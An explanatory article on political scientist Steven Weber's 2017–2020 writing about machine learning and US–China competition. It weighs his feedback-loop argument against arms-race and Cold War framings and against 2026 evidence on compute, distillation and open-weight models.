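# Steven Weber on AI, security and US–China competition

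## Who is Steven Weber, and what has he written about AI and world politics?

Steven Weber is a political scientist who joined the University of California, Berkeley, in 1989 and later founded its Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research group on digital security. He studies which countries profit from technology industries and what governments do about it. Between 2017 and 2020 he wrote several texts on artificial intelligence and world politics. The most direct is a short essay, *The U.S. Versus China . . . Versus the Rest?* (2018). Weber thought the AI "arms race" between the United States and China, which had become a common topic that year, might matter less than the two countries' relations with the rest of the world.

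### Career

Weber earned a bachelor's degree in history and international development at Washington University in 1982, entered Stanford's medical school that autumn, and began studying political science there two years later while still a medical student. In the CV attached to his *Declaration of Professor Steven Weber* (2020), a court document, he lists himself only as an "M.D. Student" from 1982 to 1987, though some short biographies credit him with an M.D. Analysis Group's profile *Steven Weber* lists a Ph.D. and an M.A., both in political science.

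Weber, who doubted the AI arms race in 2018, began his career studying the Cold War arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. His dissertation won the American Political Science Association's 1989 award for the best in international relations. His first book, *Cooperation and Discord in US-Soviet Arms Control* (1991), examined which bargaining strategies got the two countries to cooperate.

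He soon moved towards economics. He spent 1992 in London as a consultant to the president of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which was set up to help former communist countries build market economies. That year he also co-wrote *The Highest Stakes*, on the economic foundations of security. In 2005 he and Jennifer Bussell published an article on whether information technology would change the balance of power between rich and poor countries, well before people asked the same question about machine learning.

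His best-known book is *The Success of Open Source* (2004). Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on, and Berggruen Institute's profile *Steven Weber* describes the book as one of the first extensive studies of how the community behind it works. Weber argued there that giving code away can be a better way to build intellectual products, according to Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Steven Weber*. This seems slightly at odds with his later worry that a few countries would pull far ahead in machine learning, because a lead should be hard to keep if people can copy code freely. He and Charlotte Stanton, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, addressed this in an interview-style article, *The World Isn’t Ready for AI to Upend the Global Economy*. Weber and Stanton (2019) wrote that governments cannot really contain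 the basic science, but can restrict exports of data, access to specialised hardware and the movement of the most talented researchers.

The Berkeley center started in 2015 with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. Weber brought to it long experience in scenario planning, in which an adviser works out several plausible futures and asks a client how each would affect its decisions. He has done this with more than a hundred companies and government bodies, according to *Steven Weber*, a profile from the University of California research institute CITRIS. The 2018 essay seems to reflect this experience. Its claims are mostly conditional, and the main one is that the United States and China might pull ahead of all other countries "for a decade or more". Because this is a scenario with a rough time horizon, it is harder to prove wrong than a forecast would be.

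Weber has done advisory work throughout his academic career. An older biography from the Munk School at the University of Toronto lists him as senior policy adviser with the Glover Park Group, a Washington consultancy. According to his Technical.ly author page, he has worked with technology firms and received research funding from several, including Google and Microsoft. Technology companies have also hired him as an expert in lawsuits. Readers should know about these ties because large technology companies are central actors in his arguments, though the ties do not discredit those arguments.

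Analysis Group, an economic consultancy that offers Weber as an expert, lists him as Professor of the Graduate School at Berkeley's School of Information and as a partner at Breakwater Strategy, an advisory firm. Berkeley gives the first title to retired professors who remain active in research. Analysis Group refers to his directorship of the cybersecurity center in the past tense, but CITRIS and Scholars Strategy Network still call him its faculty director, probably because their pages are out of date.

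### The vocabulary

A programmer normally writes the instructions that a computer follows. This works for arithmetic, where people can state the rules, but not for recognising a face or keeping one's balance while catching a football, because nobody knows how to write those rules down. Weber and Stanton use these examples to introduce machine learning, which is software that improves at a task by learning from data. The software uses statistics to find patterns in a very large data set and builds its own procedure, or algorithm, from them. It then refines the algorithm's predictions by running it on new data.

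*What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics* (Stanton, Lung and colleagues, 2019), a longer Carnegie paper from the same year with Weber among its six authors, describes a "machine learning value chain" with five stages: collecting data, storing them, preparing them, training an algorithm and developing an application that people will pay for. The paper gives the example of a company that wants software to tell female faces from male ones. Workers first label some of the pictures by hand. The algorithm identifies the features that go with each label, then predicts the label for every remaining face. The process therefore takes a good deal of human labour before the algorithm can make any predictions.

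Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence. According to figures that Stanton and colleagues cite, it accounted for most of the field's technical advances in 2019 and drew nearly 60 percent of the investment. Weber prefers the term "machine learning" to "AI". In 2018 he wrote that it carries "fewer science-fiction connotations". Two years later he called it the more accurate description, because algorithms, like people, make mistakes and learn from them. This second reason supported his defense of TikTok's recommendation algorithm against the charge of political censorship, since a few wrongly removed videos are weak evidence of deliberate censorship if algorithms learn by making mistakes. Weber does not always keep to the narrower term, and he and Stanton wrote "AI" throughout the 2019 interview, including in its title.

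Weber's argument depends most on the idea that machine learning is a general purpose technology, one that changes production across most of the economy. His nineteenth-century example is steam locomotion. He cites machine learning's uses in retail management, autonomous driving and drug discovery, and expects it to reach almost every production process. He and Stanton explained why. Making a car takes thousands of steps, and so does deciding whether a skin biopsy is malignant. People could improve, reorder or add steps in a nearly infinite number of combinations. An algorithm that predicts which changes will help can search those combinations far more efficiently than people can, and may find gains that no human would have imagined.

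Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose work Weber cites, had described AI in a similar way a few months earlier. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to the combustion engine and electricity. Horowitz was writing about military power, and he argued that AI is more like these "enabling" technologies than like any particular weapon.

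That comparison already makes the phrase "arms race" a somewhat poor fit. In an arms race, two rivals build up weapons in response to each other, and each treats the other's lead as a danger. People who apply the phrase to AI cast the United States and China as the rivals and AI as the weapon. Weber keeps the phrase in inverted commas. He calls the two countries "peer competitors" in the same essay, so he does not deny the rivalry, but he doubts whether a story with only two players can capture what matters most.

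Decoupling means the deliberate separation of US and Chinese technology, data, supply chains and markets. In its physical form, according to *The US, China and ‘Technology War’* on the Asian news site The AsiaN, each power shuts the other out of manufacturing that involves sensitive technologies, and two parallel networks of trade and investment form. Limits on foreign students and joint research can follow, along with pressure on smaller countries to pick a side. The article contrasts this with a trade war, which governments usually start to protect particular industries and settle once the economic pain has spread widely enough. Competition over technology has no natural end point because it rests on national security.

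Both governments had taken steps in this direction before Weber wrote most of the texts below. Stanton and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law requiring foreign companies to store Chinese customers' data in China, and a US decision to block a Chinese investor from buying a leading American semiconductor maker.

### The texts, 2017 to 2020

Seven texts contain nearly all of what Weber has published on AI and the two powers.

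- April 2017, the journal *Business and Politics*. Weber (2017), in *Data, development, and growth*, asks whether it affects a country's development if it exports raw data and imports finished data products. His answer is yes, and he goes on to policies such as data localisation, meaning rules that keep data inside national borders.
- May 2018, the online journal *First Monday*. Ahmed and Weber (2018), in *China’s long game in techno-nationalism*, compare China's cybersecurity law with three earlier attempts to regulate information technology, the first of them in 1999. They conclude that economic concerns consistently outweighed the security claims in laws aimed at foreign firms. Techno-nationalism is policy that treats domestic technology as a source of national power and favours it over foreign technology.
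- July 2018, *Duck of Minerva*, a blog for scholars of international relations. This is the essay on the US, China and "the rest". At the end Weber asks his colleagues to start working on alliances, on choosing sides and on how the leaders might share technology with their friends.
- Early 2019, the journal *Global Asia*. Weber and Nicholas (2019), in *Data, Rivalry and Government Power*, expect machine learning to open a new period of rivalry between states, above all between Washington and Beijing. Gabriel Nicholas was then a fellow of New York University's Center for Cybersecurity.
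- August 2019, the Carnegie Endowment. Stanton and colleagues measure how the five stages of the value chain are spread around the world and sort countries into fast movers (China and the United States), moderate movers and slow starters. The interview with Stanton followed in October.
- Autumn 2019, Harvard University Press. *Bloc by Bloc: How to Organize a Global Enterprise for the New Regional Order* is a book about multinational organisations. Its thesis, in Analysis Group's summary, is that technology rules and standards increasingly define economic geography. A bloc in this sense is a group of economies with common rules, which need not be neighbours on the map.
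- September 2020, the federal district court in Washington. TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, were suing to stop President Trump from banning the app, and they retained Weber as an expert. In his declaration he found no evident national security rationale for a ban.

These are different kinds of evidence. The 2017 article was peer reviewed (Weber thanks two anonymous reviewers), and the Hewlett Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation funded the research through programmes that he helped to run. The 2018 essay is a blog post of a few pages with no data. Weber supports it with economic reasoning and what he had seen as a development adviser in the Middle East. The numbers are in the Carnegie paper, whose six authors call their own measures "useful, albeit imperfect". For example, they estimate the supply of data scientists from the number of science and engineering graduates. The TikTok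 declaration is sworn testimony, but one side in a lawsuit commissioned it and Weber confined it to one company and one executive order, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about separating the US and Chinese economies in general.

Weber's emphasis also shifted between 2018 and 2019. The 2018 blog post puts less emphasis on the contest between Washington and Beijing than on the gap between them and other countries. The published summary of his 2019 essay with Nicholas emphasizes the rivalry between the two. These positions are compatible, since the two countries can compete with each other while both move further ahead of the rest, but quoting only the 2018 post makes Weber sound more relaxed about the rivalry than he was a year later.

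The public record on Weber is thin after 2020. Neither of the two biographies that Analysis Group has published lists a book later than *Bloc by Bloc*, and there is little evidence of whether he has since changed his mind about AI. All seven texts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. When Weber wrote about machine learning products, he had in mind map applications, driverless cars and video recommendations, not systems that write software or prove theorems. His claims therefore can't be taken as his opinion in 2026.

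The texts are also about economics and state power. They do not address AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The dangers Weber describes come from people and governments. In the 2018 essay he imagines states corrupting one another's data sets to spoil the algorithms that learn from them. With Stanton he warns that countries left behind may decide to "disrupt or attack the leaders rather than try to compete". He also asked himself whether the Chinese government could turn TikTok's algorithm into a propaganda tool.

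## Why did Weber expect machine learning to widen the gap between countries?

Weber thought whoever was already good at machine learning would improve faster than everyone else. In his 2018 essay, he attributed this to a positive feedback loop, which he described first for firms and then applied to countries.

### The loop

Weber used the example of a map application. An excellent one attracts many users, and the firm uses their data to improve its algorithms. The next version is therefore better and attracts more users. This cycle can be fast because a firm can update a data product every day or more often, which no maker of physical goods can match. Weber concluded that the leader should pull away from its competitors faster and faster.

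Weber acknowledged that no loop of this kind runs forever. But he thought the worry was justified until someone could explain why, when and how this one would slow down, because it might otherwise produce natural monopolies, markets in which no challenger can catch the dominant supplier. Whether the same reasoning extended from firms to countries also depended, he wrote, on how data and algorithms move across borders.

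Whether the gap widens depends on the shape of the loop, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two countries score 100 and 80 on some measure of machine learning quality. If each country's percentage growth in a round equals a tenth of its score, the leader grows 10 percent in the first round and the follower 8 percent, so the gap widens from 20 points to 23.6. If quality instead has a ceiling of 200 and each country closes a fifth of its remaining distance to that ceiling in every round, the gap narrows to 16 points after the first round.

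| Rule | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate rises with the score | 100 and 80 (gap 20) | 110 and 86.4 (gap 23.6) | 122.1 and 93.9 (gap 28.2) |
| Each closes a fifth of the distance to 200 | 100 and 80 (gap 20) | 120 and 104 (gap 16) | 136 and 123.2 (gap 12.8) |

Better products can bring in more users and more data under either rule, but the rules differ in how much the extra data improve the product. With a ceiling, the follower gains more per round because it has more left to learn. Many products plausibly have a ceiling; a map, for example, cannot be more than perfectly accurate. Weber's conclusion requires the growth rate to rise with the lead. If both countries grew by 10 percent a round, they would go from 100 and 80 to 110 and 88, and the leader would still be 1.25 times as good as the follower.

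Weber's caveat is also important, though brief. If the growth in the table's first row happened continuously instead of in steps, the leader's score would become infinite after ten rounds. Something has to stop that growth, but the essay gives no estimate of when, beyond the remark that the two leaders might pull away for a decade or more.

### Talent, institutions and software that does not wear out

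Weber thought human capital was at least as important as data, because the firm with the most sophisticated products can offer a good data scientist a high salary, the best data sets, the most interesting problems and the most talented colleagues. Venture capital, basic research and specialised legal and marketing services then grow up around such firms.

Pay and migration still follow roughly the pattern he described. Early-career salaries at the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, even after adjusting for purchasing power, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The essay adds that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay.

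Weber also drew on the economist Paul Romer's concept of "meta-ideas", which are ideas about how to support the production and transmission of other ideas. Romer's examples in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth* include the patent, which he credits to seventeenth-century Britain, and the modern research university, which he credits to nineteenth-century North America. For machine learning, Weber had in mind questions such as how to manage intellectual property in algorithms and which labour market institutions suit an economy that runs on them. He expected the leading countries to answer these questions first, because people find such answers by trial and error in working markets rather than by thinking in isolation.

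Romer was less sure about this. He wrote that nobody knows where the next major meta-idea will emerge, and his own examples don't favour the leader, since Britain was the leading industrial power for much of the century in which North Americans built their research universities. He also put far more weight on catching up than Weber did. By his figures, income per person in China grew by almost 6 percent a year between 1975 and 2000, a rate that doubles it every twelve years, partly because Chinese firms could adopt ideas that the rest of the world already used. Weber expected catch-up to "recede into the background". For that to happen, machine learning has to be harder to copy than the ideas China imported before 2000, and Weber does not really argue this in the essay.

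Finally, algorithms do not wear out as shoes and bridges do, and data products tend to improve with use. In a driverless car, the software improves while the tyres age. Tyres are also a commodity that many countries can make, so Weber expected most of the gain in value to go to whoever supplies the software.

This is a good account of where profits go within a product, but it explains less about which country stays ahead. A copied algorithm lasts as long as the original, and the hardware that runs it does age. Stanton and colleagues, in the Carnegie paper that Weber co-wrote a year later, note that a hardware component may become obsolete after three years. A lead based on chips therefore needs constant spending in a way that a lead based on accumulated data would not.

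### Raw data out, finished products in

Weber had worked out the consequences for poorer countries in *Data, development, and growth* in 2017, a year before the essay. He starts from twentieth-century theories of economic development and considers whether they also apply to trade in data. He cites Alexander Hamilton's 1791 report on manufactures, an early case for protecting young industries, and Cardoso and Faletto's book on dependency in Latin America.

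Weber argued, according to the summary in VoxEU's *Data are a development issue*, that data are cheap and plentiful in developing countries, but analysing them is costly because the necessary infrastructure and highly skilled people are scarce. Local entrepreneurs therefore have little reason to start analysis firms when their customers can import the finished product. Using those imports generates more data for the foreign supplier, so the imbalance grows over time. In the bleak version, countries with large pools of data and the skill to analyse them form a core, while the others become a periphery and may gradually lose their capacity to innovate.

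This is similar to the familiar worry about exporting raw materials and importing manufactures, except that a country improves a foreign map application by using it, whereas a country that exports copper and imports cable does not improve the foreign factory by using the cable. Weber therefore rejected the view that free data flows benefit everyone, and thought governments were right to ask what they were exporting. Besides data localisation, he considered import substitution, the replacement of imports with local products.

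Economists have since built models with different results. Chang, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Production, Trade, and Cross-Border Data Flows*, model two countries whose consumers produce raw data as a by-product of their purchases. In the model, the country that is worse at using data gains a "latecomer's advantage" when data can cross the border. The result is theoretical, so it does not refute Weber, but it shows that an unequal exchange of data can leave the weaker side better off. His pessimism depends on the further assumption that importing data products stops a country from learning to make them.

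In 2018 Weber extended the worry to rich countries. He could not see how France or Italy would produce a competitor to Google or China's Baidu without subsidies and protection on a historic scale, and he wondered whether they might do better to accept a role as consumers. He also doubted that either could build first-rate military equipment once algorithms mattered more than steel. He thought developing countries were worse off. Japan, Korea and China had moved from simple to advanced manufacturing, but Weber saw no similar path from low-wage factories to machine learning, and he expected robots and algorithms to destroy much of the low-wage work.

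### The value chain in 2019

Stanton and colleagues quantified this pattern in the Carnegie paper. No agency publishes figures on who trains algorithms or prepares data, so they used proxies, which are things they could count and expected to vary with what they wanted to know.

| Stage | Proxy | Main figures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Users of smartphones and tablets | China 1.22 billion, India 0.44 billion | Counts people, not the data that firms can actually use |
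| Data storage | Hyperscale data centers, the largest type | United States 40%; China, Japan and the United Kingdom together 20% | The US share includes American-owned centers abroad |
| Data preparation | Science and engineering graduates; workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | China 4.7 million graduates, India 2.6 million; 75% of Mechanical Turk workers in the United States | Few graduates become data scientists, and the share may vary by country; covers one American marketplace |
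| Algorithm training | Highly cited patent families; sales of specialised chips | United States 28,031 families, Japan 6,221, China 691; US firms sold all graphics processors in 2017 and 2018 | Recent patents have had less time to gather citations |
| Application development | Mobile app developers | Asia and the Pacific 33%, Europe 30%, North America 29% | Regions only, with data from 2014 |

A patent family is a group of patents on the same invention, and a high citation count suggests that other inventors found it useful. On this measure the United States led China by about forty to one, though China owned the most machine learning patents overall. The paper still classes both countries as "fast movers" because it sorts countries by how widely they invest, not by what they have achieved. Fast movers put money into most or all of the five stages. Moderate movers concentrate on a few. For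 example, Germany, Japan and Taiwan focused on data centers and supercomputers, while Australia and South Korea focused on research and education. Most developing countries are "slow starters" that have not yet invested much in any stage.

The paper covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether gaps were growing. Some of its figures also fit poorly with an argument built on data. India came second in both device users and graduates, but the authors do not count it as a fast mover. The United States had far fewer device users than China and about a ninth as many graduates, but it was ahead in chips, data centers and influential patents.

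The paper is also somewhat more hopeful than Weber's solo work. It suggests that slow starters could enter through data labelling, because classifying images requires little English. It cites Brazil, where cheap electricity had attracted a few hyperscale data centers, and Kenya, where 83 percent of people were online. Still, the authors expected inequality between countries to rise. Over the previous quarter century, they wrote, industrial manufacturing had reduced it while increasing inequality within countries.

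### The United States and China since then

If the leader pulls away ever faster, the United States should have widened its lead over China too. It has stayed ahead, but its lead has not kept growing. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

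The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Raschka measures how long ago the best publicly available proprietary model reached the same score as a given open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The lag at release shrank across three Chinese models on his list, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

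These numbers may understate the lag because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A steady lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability if progress is speeding up, since three months of work then brings more improvement than it used to. Even so, Weber's simple model does not imply that a follower would stay three to seven months behind for several years.

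One reason is that user data turned out to matter less than he expected. Developers of large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, start by training them on huge collections of existing text, which a company can gather before it has any customers. Computing power is scarcer, and Epoch AI calls it the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a richer company can also test more ideas. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to the gap in computing power between the two countries, which has not changed much either.

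Another reason is that Chinese developers can learn from American models directly. They ask a stronger model many questions and train their own on the answers, a technique loosely called distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Anthropic's Claude, although about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

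Distillation partly reverses Weber's loop. A better product attracts more users, as he wrote, but some of them are competitors who use it to catch up. The owner can prevent this only by restricting access, which means giving up customers.

Open-weight models also weaken the loop, because Moonshot does not receive data from a hospital that runs a downloaded copy of Kimi on its own computers. Chinese developers have nonetheless won users with such models, and Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Feedback may still operate through industry. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the open-model strategy as a pair of reinforcing loops that strengthen China's industrial position.

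The gap may now widen for a different reason from the one Weber gave. In November 2026 the US government tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic blocked more distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures were delaying flagship models, including GLM-5.5 from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If China falls further behind in 2027, computing power and government policy will probably explain more of it than map users or their equivalents.

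A different feedback loop could still produce the acceleration that Weber described. Companies with the most computing power can run more copies of the best models and use them to speed up their own AI research. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and would probably become much larger within a few years, which could widen the gap even if each side's share of computing power stayed the same. This loop depends little on users' data, but it shares the essential feature of Weber's, that being ahead makes a developer improve faster.

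### Everyone else

Weber's prediction that two countries would dominate has held up better than his explanation for it. The Stanford index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, Caixin Global reports, and the leading open-weight models also come from those two countries. France did produce a serious developer, Mistral AI, without the historic subsidies that Weber thought necessary. But Epoch AI cites Mistral as a company with relatively little computing power, so it is a weak counterexample to his doubts about a French Google.

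There is less evidence on developing countries. A World Bank blog post argues that generative AI may widen the existing data divide, because only the biggest technology companies can afford to develop the underlying models and much of the training data comes from richer countries. The post does not measure this effect. Its argument is close to Weber's from 2017, but adds the cost of building a model to the cost of analysing data.

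Open-weight models change the choice Weber described for these countries, between building their own products and consuming someone else's. A company in Kenya can now download a model that matches the best proprietary model from about three months earlier, adapt it to local languages or crops, and keep the data it collects. The company still has to pay for computers to run the model and depends on Moonshot or Amazon to release the next one.

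## How does his account differ from an arms race or a new Cold War?

American officials who discuss AI and foreign policy usually talk about China. In a clip that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Weber's 2018 essay also starts from the United States and China but gives other countries a much larger part.

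### The case for an arms race

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made an early version of the case in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest in 2019. After consulting an unnamed technology industry leader, he argued that China had become America's equal in AI and would probably overtake it.

Allison's main evidence was the amount of data that Chinese companies could collect. The payment app WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States, and the companies learned something about a customer from every payment. Chinese startups had also attracted half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018, against two fifths for American ones. Allison thought the United States would do better if progress came from scientific breakthroughs, because half of the leading researchers worked for American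 companies. He thought China would have the advantage, because of its data, if progress came mostly from applying known methods. His best guess was that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly move ahead.

Allison thought coming second in AI was dangerous for military reasons. A fighter pilot observes, orients, decides and acts, and the pilot who completes this cycle faster wins. AI can complete it many times faster than a person, so Allison expected that armed forces would have to adopt it. He quoted Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, who said that the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years". The leader would also be the first to learn which existing weapons had become obsolete. In 1914, for example, a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in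 one morning, after Britain had spent its money on a battle fleet.

More recent advocates base the case on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people can. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, which is sceptical of their argument, breaks it into four claims: competition between the United States and China is all that matters, AGI is close, whoever builds it first will probably win, and America's big advantage is its control over the chips needed to train powerful models. The post attributes these beliefs to Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, Matt Pottinger, who was a deputy adviser under President Trump, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They conclude that Washington should deny China the chips. In September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed a warning from Amodei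 about Chinese AI as "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Most of the case for a race depends on the claim that being first brings a lasting advantage. If it doesn't, coming second would not be a disaster, even if AGI were close and chips were scarce. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that some people expect rivals to copy breakthroughs quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and costlier. Weber expected rivals to become less able to catch up, which puts him closer to the advocates of the race than his doubts about the phrase "arms race" suggest.

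### Weber's alternative

In 2018, Weber doubted that the US–China rivalry would turn out to be the most important relationship. He did not deny that the rivalry existed, and the published summary of his 2019 essay with Nicholas centres on it.

| | Allison | The AGI case | Weber in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the players are | The United States and China | The United States and China | The United States, China and everyone else |
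| What they compete for | Military and economic leadership | Building AGI first | Economic growth and security, through data, talent and markets |
| What a lead brings | An advantage in war that could last for years | An overwhelming long-term advantage | Faster improvement, perhaps for a decade or more |
| What policy follows | A national effort, worldwide recruitment of talent, and talks with China about limits | Keeping advanced chips from China | Decisions about data flows, subsidies and foreign investment; alliances and technology sharing |

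Weber forecasts that alliances, choosing sides and technology sharing will matter most, perhaps along with attacks on rivals' data. He is least specific about policy and does not tell Washington or Beijing what to do.

Weber's account is more useful than the arms-race framing to the French or Kenyan government, which is not in the race but still has to decide whose products to buy and on what terms. It also gives the leading countries a different motive for sharing technology. In an arms race, a country shares technology mainly to strengthen its allies. If Weber's feedback loop works, every foreign user also improves the leader's product, so the leader should want to spread the product widely while keeping the algorithm to itself. Weber does not say this, but it follows from his argument and would make technology sharing less generous than it sounds.

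### Why would China keep up?

Weber's reasoning has a gap. If whoever is ahead improves faster, the United States should leave China behind just as China leaves France behind.

Adding a third country to the invented example from the previous section shows the problem. Three countries score 100, 80 and 40, and each country's percentage growth in a round equals a tenth of its score. After two rounds, the gap between the top two has grown from 20 points to about 28, and the gap between the lower two from 40 to about 51. The rule does not keep the top two together. If they started almost level, at 100 and 99, they could stay close for a while, with a gap of only about 1.5 points after two rounds. But the 2019 Carnegie paper described two countries that were not level, each far ahead of the other at different stages of the value chain.

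A better reply is that separate national markets sustain separate loops, which is consistent with Weber's caveat about data crossing borders. If people in China mostly use Chinese products, their data improve those products however good the American ones become. This fits Allison's evidence. WeChat Pay had gained its 900 million users in China, and he noted that the Chinese government protected companies in its domestic market wherever it could.

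This reply probably preserves the idea of two leaders, but it changes the argument. If the home market drives the loop, China's loop should run faster because China has more people. Allison expected China to overtake the United States partly for this reason. Seven years later, the best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by some months. Allison also wrote that brainpower matters more than computing power in AI. Epoch AI now finds nearly the reverse among the leading developers.

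A large population isn't enough, or India would have been a leader too. People have to use domestic products, and whether they do depends partly on government policy. The gap between the two leaders and everyone else then seems to result more from size and protection than from machine learning itself. A group of countries with a large enough joint market could try to start a loop of its own. Weber doubted that France and Italy could afford enough protection, but he considered each country separately.

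Recent history also fits Weber's account poorly. Allison wrote that as late as 2015, the large American technology companies placed their Chinese competitors in the third tier, alongside German and French firms. By 2019 he considered China a peer. Even if Allison exaggerated, China caught up quickly in an industry where Weber expected followers to fall further behind.

### Could a small lead be decisive?

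Being three months behind a rival could do more harm in air defence, where a country could in principle lose a war, than in map applications, where a company loses some customers. If small leads matter that much, the narrow gap between the United States and China is more important than the wide gap between China and Brazil, and the arms-race framing could be right even if Weber is also right about the economics. Weber says little about this in his essay beyond expressing doubts about French and Italian military equipment, and he refers readers to Horowitz for the military implications.

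In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free nuclear powers from the threat of annihilation. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear rival would need a plan that worked the first time, because nobody can test such an attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a country with a huge lead in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade such a rival. Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

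This is a strong argument against the most extreme version of the race, in which the winner can dictate terms to everyone, but a weaker one against a race for smaller advantages. A country could still gain a great deal from better cyberattacks, or from winning a naval battle that neither side wanted to turn into a nuclear war.

Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may strike first. Politicians who keep saying that the first country to reach AGI wins could therefore create some of the danger they describe. The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the main risk is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because it pushes companies and governments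 to cut corners on safety. Weber's essay does not discuss accidents.

Governments and companies also lack a clear vision of what winning would mean, according to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a journal article on the website of the research firm Rhodium Group. Weber's idea that two countries might accelerate away from the rest is similarly unclear, since he does not say how to measure their lead.

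### The Cold War comparison

Beyond an arms race, a cold war suggests opposing ideologies, rival groups of allies and a standoff that lasts for decades. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications and major policy documents, and traces the term "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018. Weber's essay appeared three months earlier, so he was not responding to it. Writers who accept the term point to military investment in AI on both sides, and to the belief that AI will affect the contest between democracies and authoritarian governments.

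Critics of the term think it exaggerates China's abilities, much as American officials once exaggerated the Soviet Union's when they believed in a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist. This objection has weakened. One source in the review counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, while Stanford's 2026 count was 50 American and 30 Chinese.

Other critics ask who benefits. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, both warned about losing to China. In the same period, Palantir won defense contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. Their financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell to the Pentagon, though it doesn't show that Karp and Wang were wrong.

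He and Heeks also object that a story about two powers leaves out third countries. This resembles Weber's concern, but their reasoning is different. They suspect that the story misrepresents how AI capabilities are spread around the world, and they want more research on what third countries are doing for themselves. Weber thought the two powers really might dominate, and he worried about the consequences for everyone else.

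His forecast also resembles the Cold War more than he acknowledges, since countries then also formed alliances, chose sides and shared technology with friends. The main difference is that, in Weber's account, the leaders profit directly from countries on the losing side of the gap, which are their customers and sources of data.

Weber studied the Cold War early in his career. His 1991 book, *Cooperation and Discord in US-Soviet Arms Control*, covers missile defences, missiles carrying several warheads that can hit separate targets, and anti-satellite weapons. The two governments limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, but they failed to keep multiple warheads off their missiles, and their talks on anti-satellite weapons ended without a treaty. Weber drew on game theory, especially Robert Axelrod's work on "tit for tat", a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's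 last move. He concluded that cooperation came only from strategies close to "enhanced contingent restraint", his term for a state holding back first and then continuing only if its rival also holds back.

In a 1990 article, "Realism, Detente, and Nuclear Weapons", Weber sought to explain détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s. He argued that nuclear weapons had changed the international system. Because neither superpower could win a nuclear war, both had an interest in keeping the system stable, and they became its joint custodians.

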